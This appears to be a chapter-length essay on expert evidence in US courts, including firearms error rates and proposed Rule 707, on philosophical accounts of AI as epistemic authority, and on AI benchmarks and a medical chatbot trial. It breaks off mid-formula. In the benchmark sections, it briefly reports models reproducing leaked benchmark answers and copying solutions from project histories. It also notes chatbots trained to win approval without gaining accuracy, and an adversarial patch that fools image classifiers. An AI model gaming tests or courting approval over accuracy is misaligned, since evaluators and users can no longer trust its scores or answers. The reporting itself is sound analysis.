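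An amendment that took effect in December 2023 added that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, which are for the jury. For example, a judge who doubted that an engineer had examined enough tyres might let him testify without first finding his testimony reliable, and leave the jurors to decide how much to rely on it.

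These rules bind federal courts, but each state chooses its own. Many states have adopted a test like *Daubert*'s, but New York courts still require general acceptance, as does Pennsylvania's rule on experts. The local courts of Washington, D.C., where the acceptance test began, gave it up in 2016.

### Matching cartridges to guns

The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about forensic comparison, in which an examiner decides whether two marks have the same source. When a gun fires, it leaves scratches and dents on the bullet and on the metal cartridge case that held the powder. A firearms examiner uses a comparison microscope to view a cartridge case from the crime scene beside one fired from the suspect's gun, and judges whether the marks agree well enough to have come from one gun. The examiners' professional association calls the standard "sufficient agreement", and each examiner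 decides from training and experience what is sufficient.

For decades, firearms examiners accepted one another's methods, and courts admitted their testimony. If those examiners counted as the relevant field, there was little dispute that their methods passed an acceptance test. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The report argued that where a method depends on an examiner's judgement, only studies with known answers can show that it is valid. In such a study, researchers fire the guns themselves, give many examiners pairs of cartridge cases, and count the mistakes.

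The council found that most existing studies had a flaw. They gave examiners a set of fired bullets and a set of guns, and every bullet had come from one of the guns. An examiner could match the easy ones and work out the rest by elimination, as one does with the last pieces of a jigsaw, but a detective's suspect may not own the right gun at all. The council accepted the design of only one study, which the Ames Laboratory in Iowa had completed in 2014. In it, 218 examiners each made 15 comparisons of cartridge cases, with these results:

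| True source | "Same gun" | "Inconclusive" | "Different gun" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

The examiners were clearly skilled. They said "same gun" for 98.6 per cent of the pairs from one gun and 1 per cent of the pairs from different guns. But some examiners had told juries that their method was practically infallible, a claim that is hard to reconcile with 22 false matches. The council concluded that one study was not enough to establish the method's validity. If courts admitted the testimony anyway, it wanted jurors to hear the error rate.

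The FBI replied within days that the council had overlooked published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. In 2021 the Justice Department denied that only the kind of study the council preferred could establish validity. It also objected to applying a study's average error rate to a particular examiner in a particular case.

The Ames results support that last objection, because five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. The average therefore overstates the error rate of most examiners and greatly understates that of those five. But a jury cannot know which kind of examiner is testifying unless someone has tested her. The department's point is a good reason to test each examiner, but not to withhold all information about error from the jury.

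Ames and the FBI ran a larger study, in which 173 examiners declared false matches in about 0.7 per cent of comparisons of bullets from different guns and 0.9 per cent of comparisons of cartridge cases. This answers the complaint that nobody had repeated the first study. But two examiners who compared the same pair from different guns gave the same answer only 36.5 per cent of the time. Many of these disagreements were minor, because three of the five points on the scale were grades of "inconclusive". Even so, examiners who all accept a method may apply it quite differently.

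### What to do with "inconclusive"

The error rate in the first Ames study depends on what one does with the 735 inconclusive answers about different guns.

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | Error rate for different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as acceptable | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave it out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count it as a mistake | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

The council left inconclusive answers out and reported an error rate of 1 in 66, which it thought could be as high as 1 in 46 given the size of the study. It reasoned that a jury mostly needs to know how often an examiner who reaches a conclusion is wrong. Practitioners defend "inconclusive" as the honest answer when the marks are poor, and point out that it implicates nobody. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich objected in 2020 that if researchers never count it as a mistake, an examiner can get a perfect score by giving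 it every time.

Counting every inconclusive answer as a mistake seems unfair, since some cartridge cases carry too few marks for anyone to decide. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to rule out a gun of the right make and model on the scratches alone, so they have to answer "inconclusive" instead. But ignoring these answers could understate the error rate, because examiners who know they are being tested may be more cautious than they are at work. If they would have declared a match at work in even a tenth of the 735 inconclusive comparisons, the rate of false matches would rise from 1 per cent to more than 4 per cent. The best remedy is to slip test samples into ordinary casework, so that examiners don't know when they are being tested.

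An inconclusive answer is also evidence. In this study, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 34 per cent of the pairs from different guns and only 1 per cent of the pairs from the same gun. A juror would probably ignore that answer, though it should make her doubt that the defendant's gun was the one used. The ratio would vary with each laboratory's policy, but the table shows why one error rate can't summarise an examiner's competence.

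The Supreme Court of Maryland, which had adopted the *Daubert* approach only three years earlier, considered these studies in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). By four votes to three, it held that an examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun, because the studies did not support so strong a claim. He could have testified that the marks were consistent with that gun. The court could limit the testimony to what the test results supported instead of accepting or rejecting all of it.

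### Judges as laypeople

Judges who apply *Daubert* have to assess methods in fields as different as toxicology and tyre engineering. Rehnquist (1993), in his separate opinion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, agreed that the Federal Rules had displaced the acceptance test but objected to what the majority put in its place. He did not understand what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on whether it could be falsified, and suspected that some other judges wouldn't either. He didn't think the rules gave judges the duty or the authority to become "amateur scientists".

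A survey of 400 state trial judges bears him out. Sophia Gatowski, Shirley Dobbin and colleagues reported in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001) that the great majority supported the judge's role in screening experts, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. Most understood peer review and general acceptance. The judges therefore had the best grasp of the criteria that concern what other specialists think, and the worst grasp of those that bear most directly on whether a method works. The survey is 25 years old, and judges have had training since, but the dispute over inconclusive answers suggests that error rates are still easy to misread.

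Judges have help in assessing experts. Each side has a strong motive to expose weaknesses in the other's experts, and a federal judge may appoint an expert of her own. Asking whether anyone has tested a method is also much easier than deciding whether a conclusion is true. A judge who knows no metallurgy can understand why it matters that every bullet in a study had a matching gun, if somebody explains it to her. But she has to rely on that person to notice the flaw, and in forensic science it took a council of outside scientists to do so, long after courts had begun admitting the evidence.

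Researchers have found it hard to show that *Daubert* changed what courts admit. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the RAND Corporation examined 399 federal civil opinions from 1980 to 1999. They found that judges excluded a larger share of challenged expert evidence in the years after the decision, but that the share fell after about 1997. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues studied 693 appeals in criminal cases and found no overall change in how often courts admitted experts. Neither result is decisive, because lawyers may stop hiring weak experts once they expect judges to exclude them. The exclusion rate may then fall just when the rule is having its greatest effect.

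*Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005), by Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon, examined how often companies sued in state courts moved their cases to federal courts, which apply *Daubert*. Companies can often make this move. If *Daubert* were stricter, they should have been more likely to do so while their state used the acceptance test than after it switched to *Daubert*. Connecticut switched in 1997 and New York did not, yet Cheng and Yoon found no significant difference in how often companies moved their cases. They suggest that *Daubert* may have made judges more alert to bad science, whichever test they officially applied. The measure is indirect, since companies change courts for many reasons. It also covers only civil cases, so the finding may not hold for experts in criminal trials, such as a prosecutor's fingerprint examiner.

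### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it covers software that such a witness relies on. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the software's output without an expert. Furman, who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. In a starker example, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit.

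Bellin looks for a solution in the law of hearsay, which restricts second-hand statements. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. It therefore drafted a new Rule 707, under which machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same statement from a witness. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

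The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) counts more than 70 written comments. Some commenters thought courts had no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department argued in a 13-page letter that the existing rules were enough. Others worried about the expense. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the best tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to disclose the training data and validation studies a judge would need to see.

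The most common complaint was that the term "machine-generated" covered too much. The published draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers, but lawyers feared it would still cover the location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. To prove that a system is reliable, a party would now ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges would ask whether the training data represented the people involved in the case, whether anyone had tested the system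 in similar conditions, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had access to it.

Under the draft, if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome that finding if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. Hobbes, who ranked the ability to demonstrate a conclusion above any number of successes, might have approved of the usual rule and disliked the exception. But the exception seems reasonable, because firearms examiners can't fully explain their judgements either, and the Ames studies are the best evidence that those judgements are worth hearing.

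The committee did not send the revised draft out for comment because it wanted to hear from technical experts first. It heard from them in Boston on 15 October 2026, where panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule will not take effect soon, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Until a rule takes effect, a party who offers a program's conclusion without an expert will usually have to show only that it is relevant and authentic.

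## Whether a machine can be an expert authority

A judge can let a jury hear a program's conclusion without deciding whether the program is an authority or only a useful instrument. That question is harder to avoid now that, as Noble (2026) reports, AI systems can match and sometimes exceed people at recognising patterns in data-rich sciences. Suppose a hospital has a system that checks chest scans for tumours and is right on 95 per cent of them, while the hospital's radiologists are right on 85 per cent. A patient who believes the system's result may be deferring to an authority, as she does when she believes a doctor, or only reading an instrument.

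A thermometer measures a fever better than any doctor's hand, but people don't usually treat clocks and measuring instruments as epistemic authorities, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out. If accuracy alone made the scan reader an authority, the thermometer would be one too. But an argument that denies the scan reader any authority shouldn't imply that people are wrong to believe thermometers.

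### Authority without beliefs

Competence accounts seem at first to exclude machines. Goldman counts an expert's true beliefs, and it is doubtful that a machine that reads scans believes anything. The philosopher Rico Hauswald discusses this problem in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), and Mizrahi restates the argument Hauswald considered in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025). According to this argument, an authority must know or understand much more about a field than a novice does, which requires mental states such as belief. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are said to have no such states and therefore cannot be authorities.

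Hauswald hesitates to accept this conclusion because consulting these systems looks so much like consulting human experts. The user lacks information that the system has, can't follow how it reached its answer, and defers to it. He thinks he could deny that the systems are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority, and he chooses the last. On his account, deferring to something means taking facts about it as signs that a claim is true, where the signs are strong enough to justify believing the claim. The scan reader's outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the presence of tumours.

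Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age, and a thermometer an authority on a fever. Hauswald could accept this, since a thermometer reading gives people a reason to believe something. But "authority" would then mean only "reliable source" and would no longer refer to anything that a doctor has and a tree lacks.

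A smaller change to Goldman's definition would avoid this result. The definition could count correct answers instead of true beliefs, and still require an expert to have a substantial body of them and to be able to answer new questions. Whether or not it has a mind, the thermometer fails because it answers only one question. The scan reader comes a little closer, since every scan is new, but it cannot tell a patient whether her tumour is likely to spread. A system that could also answer questions about treatment, and was right more often than most people across the whole field, would qualify.

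### Lange's conditions

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) starts from one of Jäger's definitions, which requires an authority to be both better placed to know and prepared to help. The second condition is hard to apply to machines. If "prepared" means willing, no machine meets it, and if it means available, even a simple instrument such as a thermometer does.

Lange suggests that authority depends on a superior position and reliability, not on beliefs or an intention to communicate. He finds it plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities, so plausible that he counts this against definitions that require beliefs. His argument will persuade only readers who also find that plausible. Someone who sees the scan reader as an elaborate thermometer can keep such a definition and conclude that the system is not an authority.

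Lange's practical conditions require more than accuracy. A system must have been accurate in its domain over a sustained period, somebody must keep checking its reliability, and users must have a way to tell when they shouldn't rely on it. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet these conditions. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical trials and doctors have a way to question odd results.

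EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* explains Nick Bostrom's view that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than people's. This is the competence account in its most extreme form. But people would have to establish that the system was reliable on the question they were asking, and that would be hardest on the questions where its advantage was greatest.

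### Letting a machine's answer replace one's own reasons

If some systems are authorities, the track-record argument for preemption seems to apply to them. Lange calls the resulting view AI preemptionism. He thinks it is especially appealing when the authority is a machine, because some machines don't tire, can improve quickly and have no career to protect. Having no career to protect is less of an advantage than it looks, since the company that sells a scan-reading system has an interest in what the system finds.

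Lange rejects the view because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine. One is that authorities overlook things. Patients know this about doctors, but a system with an impressive record and hidden reasoning may seem to have taken everything into account. The scan reader may have no data except the scan, so its result can't reflect the patient's years of work with asbestos. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who examined the reasoning. This result counts against preemption only if the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, because preemption doesn't require people to follow less accurate advisers.

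Lackey raises another objection, about people whose community has taught them to trust the wrong authorities. Lange fears that AI systems can entrench such trust unnoticed, because they also select what people read and so influence the evidence people would use to judge the systems. This worry is serious for a chatbot or a news feed but less serious for the scan reader, because a biopsy will show whether there was a tumour regardless of what the patient has read.

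The remaining objection is that preemption takes away a person's reasons without replacing them. A radiologist who defers to a colleague can often reconstruct his reasoning, since they had similar training. If she defers to a system that outputs only "tumour", she gives up her own reasons without knowing the basis for the output.

Lange adds that machines lack the usual signs of failure. A struggling expert may hesitate, contradict himself or break the rules of his field. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, gives the example of a small, brightly coloured patch designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, which anyone can print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then label a photograph of the scene as a toaster, almost whatever else is in it. A colleague who kept making this mistake would lose all credibility, but the classifier's output looks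 the same as when it is right. Declining to answer is another useful sign, but Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI’s Bullshit*, mentions research that found AI models becoming less likely to decline questions they would get wrong.

This part of the argument is somewhat overstated. Many systems attach a probability to each output, and if the probabilities are well calibrated, they are a better guide to when to be careful than a doctor's frown. A broken thermometer also gives no visible sign that it is wrong, so cooks put it in ice water to see whether it reads zero. The lack of visible signs is therefore more a reason to keep testing a machine, as Lange's own conditions require, than a reason never to defer to one.

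### Weighing a machine's answer

Lange proposes that users treat an authority's output as one reason among others. He turns this into a rule, which is to defer unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. For example, its developers tested it only on adults and the patient is a child.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as missed tumours whenever the scan comes from a certain machine.
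- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. She may know that the shadow on the scan is a scar from an operation.

The rule requires more deference than the principle behind it does. Suppose that the hospital's radiologist and the system each examine 10,000 scans, and that their mistakes are independent.

| | Scans | System wrong | System's error rate |
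|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist agrees with the system | 8,150 | 75 | 0.9% |
| Radiologist disagrees | 1,850 | 425 | 23% |

The radiologist is right less often than the system, so she may not count as comparably reliable. If she doesn't, and has no new fact to point to, then under Lange's rule she should defer. Deferring is the best choice if she must pick one of the two answers, because the system is right in 77 per cent of their disagreements. But her disagreement has raised the chance that the system is wrong from 5 per cent to 23 per cent, which could be a good reason to order a biopsy. This increase counts under Lange's principle, on which she adds the output to her own reasons, but not under his rule. The benefit of combining their judgements would be smaller if she and the system tended to miss the same faint tumours.

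Lange thinks his view would also keep human experts in practice, since they must keep looking for reasons not to defer. This depends on how the hospital organises the work. A radiologist exercises her skill and gives an independent opinion if she reads each scan before seeing the system's answer, but may do neither if she sees the answer first.

### Accuracy without understanding

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that no degree of accuracy could make an AI system an expert. They rely on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's abilities and intellectual character. In their view, an expert must have a certain relation to understanding and exercise intellectual abilities, and AI systems do neither. According to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, AI systems can hold only "weak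 authority", and only in certain contexts.

This argument correctly implies that the thermometer, which is accurate but understands nothing about fevers, is not an expert. People can still believe its reading, because a source can give someone a reason to believe a claim without being an expert. For the same reason, the argument doesn't show that patients should disbelieve the scan reader.

Some human experts seem to have little understanding of the relevant kind. The Supreme Court's perfume tester may not know why he can tell 140 odours apart. Ferrario and colleagues could answer that the ability is still his own. It is harder to say what would count as evidence that a machine lacked understanding. If understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected, as Jäger says, examiners can test for it by asking what would change if one part were different. The scan reader would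 fail this test. If another system did as well on it as the specialists, anyone who still denied that the system understood the subject would have to say what else understanding involves.

Ferrario and colleagues say that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. They think questions about trust in AI should be about this hybrid. A nurse with a thermometer is a simple example, since she knows what a reading of 39 degrees means and when to take another. The proposal is less convincing when the machine is better than the person at the main task. If the radiologist overrules the system whenever they disagree, the pair is right only 85 per cent of the time. If she never overrules it, the pair's accuracy comes entirely from the system, and her contribution is to explain the results.

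### Who answers for the answer?

Mizrahi gives two reasons why language models don't deserve the respect due to an epistemic authority. The first is that they are "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective under the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair, because a thermometer can be reliable without any concern for truth. In people, indifference to truth usually leads to error, so it is good evidence against a speaker. Researchers can find out whether it leads to error in a machine by checking the machine's answers.

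Mizrahi's second argument is that an authority worthy of epistemic respect must be able to take responsibility for its outputs and answer for them, which language models cannot do. Sparrow (2025) defends a related view in *The Testimony Gap*, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. On this view, asserting something is an action, and only moral agents can give and evaluate reasons in a conversation. If nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, nobody can hold it to account for how good its outputs are as reasons for belief.

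Nobody can hold a thermometer to account either, yet its reading justifies a belief. A defender of the argument can say that the manufacturer answers for the thermometer, but a company could answer for its scan reader in the same way. People also seem able to be worth believing without being accountable. If a country made its surgeons immune from lawsuits and discipline, the careful ones would be just as reliable the next morning. Some might grow careless over time, so accountability is a good way to keep advisers reliable. It also matters after a mistake, when a patient wants an explanation or compensation, neither of which the machine can owe her.

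Koskinen's argument is harder to answer because it treats the thermometer and the scan reader differently. Like Hardwig, she starts from the fact that scientists can't check everything their work depends on. Many philosophers conclude that science requires trust, which is more than reliance. We can be disappointed by anything we rely on, but only someone who can take responsibility can betray our trust. On this view, scientists can rely on instruments as long as some trustworthy person understands them and answers for how they work, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.

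According to Koskinen, many AI systems break this chain. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to people if, given their nature, they cannot know everything relevant about it. Some computations are so fast and complex that they are essentially opaque even to the developers. Nobody can then take full, informed responsibility for the system, so there is nobody for its users to trust. Koskinen concludes that philosophers can't yet explain how using such systems fits with the trust that science requires. She considers the systems highly useful and doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using them.

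The history of the thermometer makes Koskinen's requirement look too strict. Daniel Fahrenheit was making mercury thermometers in the 1710s, more than a century before physicists agreed on what heat is. People relied on them because they gave consistent readings. Koskinen could reply that Fahrenheit understood what mattered, that mercury expands as it warms, but then it is unclear how much understanding is enough. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientists can have epistemic trust in AI-based science without full transparency. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists may rely on an opaque process if tests, its history of success and expert knowledge show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen thinks their account describes scientific practice well but leaves out trust and responsibility.

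Having someone answer for the machine's tests instead of its inner workings could restore responsibility. The engineer who validated the scan reader can say how many tumours it missed and in what kinds of patient. She can also say who decided how many false alarms were acceptable in return for fewer missed tumours, a value judgement that Koskinen would want a responsible person to make. But she can't vouch for cases unlike those she tested, and the toaster patch exploited a weakness that ordinary test photographs would never have revealed. Koskinen's argument therefore supports caution about unfamiliar cases better than it supports a general ban on trust.

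### Instrument, expert or both

Philosophers have also argued about whether AI systems are scientific instruments or experts. In 2026 Boisseau criticised the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant only to prove that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also argue that AI is a new kind of case, in which the two categories need not exclude each other.

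A machine that reads medical scans has features of both an instrument and a human expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes such systems as learned measurement instruments. A traditional instrument applies a fixed rule that its makers took from physics, such as how far mercury expands per degree. A learned one is trained on data to get from the scan to the answer, which is closer to how a trainee radiologist learns. But engineers can test it as they test other instruments, by giving it thousands of scans with known answers.

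Chatbots are harder to classify because they produce sentences. Freiman (2023) thinks that the beliefs people get from them fit neither of the usual categories, instrument-based belief and testimony. People read an instrument by interpreting signs rather than understanding statements, while theories of testimony assume a human speaker. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) earlier used the notion of quasi-testimony, on which devices can assert or testify under some conditions without being like people in every way. But using language can't make a machine an expert, since a thermometer that announced "you have a fever" would have no more medical expertise than a silent one.

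Bell doubts that new definitions help anyone decide which of two AI systems to believe. He suggests reasoning as if the system were a human adviser, except where the differences between them affect the question. A hospital choosing between two scan readers could start from Goldman's sources of evidence. It could use track records as it would for human experts. In place of an expert's interests, it would examine the maker's biases and which patients are missing from the training data. Some differences have no human equivalent. Hackers can tamper with a system, and a company can replace the model behind a familiar name, so that last year's record belongs to a different system.

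This approach seems the most useful because it involves checking whether each feature affects reliability. The hospital can follow it without deciding whether the scan reader is an instrument, an expert or both.

### Joining the community

A machine could be an expert in Collins's sense only if it were socialised into an expert community. A language model may have been trained on most of what gravitational-wave physicists have published, but it has never worked beside them. Whether this counts as socialisation depends on whether we judge the model by how it learned or by what it can do. If the physicists marked its answers blind, as they marked Collins's, it might do as well as he did. It would then have passed his test for interactional expertise without having joined the community as his definition requires.

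Collins has some reason to accept the model, since he doesn't think fluency requires a body that can perform the activity. The model also learns from examples rather than a rule book, which is roughly how novices pick up what nobody can write down. But a novice hears things that physicists never publish, such as whose results they privately doubt, and they correct her when she gets something wrong. Developers also correct models by having people rate their answers, but the raters need not be physicists. A good score would therefore show that the model was fluent, but not that physicists had accepted it as one of their own.

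Systems that predict how proteins fold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, contribute to biology but can't discuss it, whereas Collins could discuss gravitational waves but not detect them. The systems would fail an Imitation Game, but biologists still have good reason to use their predictions. This suggests that fluency and membership matter less to biologists than whether the structures are right.

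A system's agreement with a community is also weaker evidence of its competence if it learned from that community. Suppose the developers of the scan reader used radiologists' opinions as the correct answers, both to train it and to test it. It would tend to copy the radiologists' mistakes, and its 95 per cent score would measure how often it agreed with them. If they had used biopsies instead, the score would measure how often it was right. An acceptance theorist who thinks the radiologists' agreement makes an answer authoritative has no obvious reason to prefer the biopsies.

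A theorist who bases authority on acceptance by a qualified audience has to say whose acceptance would give a machine standing. If ordinary users are qualified, some systems may already have it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a study by Kapania and colleagues, who found that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes. But a charlatan's patients trust him in the same way. Radiologists are better placed to judge a scan reader, though they may be reluctant to accept a rival that could take their jobs, while a company that makes one has a motive to promote it.

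The philosopher Alessandra Buccella holds, in *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, that science is a source of authoritative knowledge only because of shared human goals, experiences and aspirations. This is plausible about which questions are worth asking. Doctors look for tumours, for example, because people don't want to die of them. But it doesn't follow that shared goals help to make a particular scan result correct.

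*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* notes that some people think accreditation confers epistemic authority. A regulator could approve the scan reader after a clinical trial, and hospitals could reasonably rely on that approval. If a later trial found that the system missed a third of tumours in women, the regulator should withdraw the approval. But patients would have had reason to doubt the system's results for women even while the approval was still valid.

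## Testing machine advisers, and winning people's acceptance

A hospital can find out how often its scan-reading software is right by testing it on scans with known answers. Chatbot developers run similar tests, but they also ask people which answers they prefer and train the chatbot on those preferences. A chatbot can therefore get better at winning approval without becoming more accurate.

### Questions with known answers

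A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct answers. Developers report the share that an AI system gets right. Benchmarks resemble the seed questions in Cooke's method, although most ignore how confident the system was. A benchmark tests competence, because nobody's opinion of the system affects its score. But people write the questions and marking rules, and OpenAI found serious faults in two widely used programming benchmarks.

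The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from real repairs to publicly available software. A model receives the unrepaired code and a description of the fault, then writes a repair without seeing the tests. The repaired code must pass tests that the faulty code failed, as well as tests that check that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks, assigning three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

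OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests accepted a repair only if it used a particular function name that the task never mentioned. Others checked for repairs to faults that the description left out. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent.

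The benchmark had also leaked. Its tasks and their solutions are on public websites, where AI developers collect training text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and original repair when given only the task's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Because faulty marking lowers a model's score and leaked answers raise it, the score alone can't show how well the model programs.

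OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. In a separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

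The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. About another quarter of the tasks had other faults, most of which should have made them harder to pass. A pass rate of 80 per cent therefore suggests that models sometimes guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

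OpenAI has an interest in these audits, since it sells models that the benchmarks rank. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model had often failed, so it was likely to find faults that lowered scores and miss those that raised them. The audits also show that a benchmark's answer key can depend on specialists' acceptance, since three engineers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified before others found the faults. But outsiders can also test the answer key, by writing a correct repair and showing that the benchmark marks it wrong.

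### When patients consult the machine

Even a sound benchmark may not predict how well people will do when they use a system. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, and revised them until they agreed which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, each person should choose. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

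Participants imagined that they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult one of three language models or to use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose an option and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

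| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right option about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

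Part of the loss occurred because the models didn't get the information they needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 per cent of the time. The participants then had to choose among the suggestions. On average a model offered 2.21 conditions, of which 34 per cent were right. The conditions in the participants' final answers were right 38.7 per cent of the time, little better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

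The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison is somewhat generous to the models working alone. They received a full written description of each case, and an answer counted as correct if any one of the conditions it named was on the doctors' list. A patient at home has no such description to give. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms patients don't think to mention, and an exam question that supplies all the symptoms doesn't test this skill.

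Exam scores were a poor guide. In several cases a model answered more than 80 per cent of the licensing-exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people who used it got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and they named the right conditions in different scenarios. A judge who applies the revised draft of Rule 707, and asks whether anyone has tested a system in similar conditions, should therefore not be satisfied with an exam score.

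A trial like this tests competence and acceptance together, because a correct suggestion helps only if the patient accepts it and rejects the others. The models date from 2024, and the participants weren't ill. Newer models would probably do better on the scenarios, but Bean and colleagues think it's unclear whether people using those models would. Medical training may not solve the problem either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well on its own.

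### Rating machines by vote

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. It opened in 2023, and its ranking soon became the standard way to compare chatbots.

Each model's rating depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. On the usual scale, the share of votes that model A should win against model B is:

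1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

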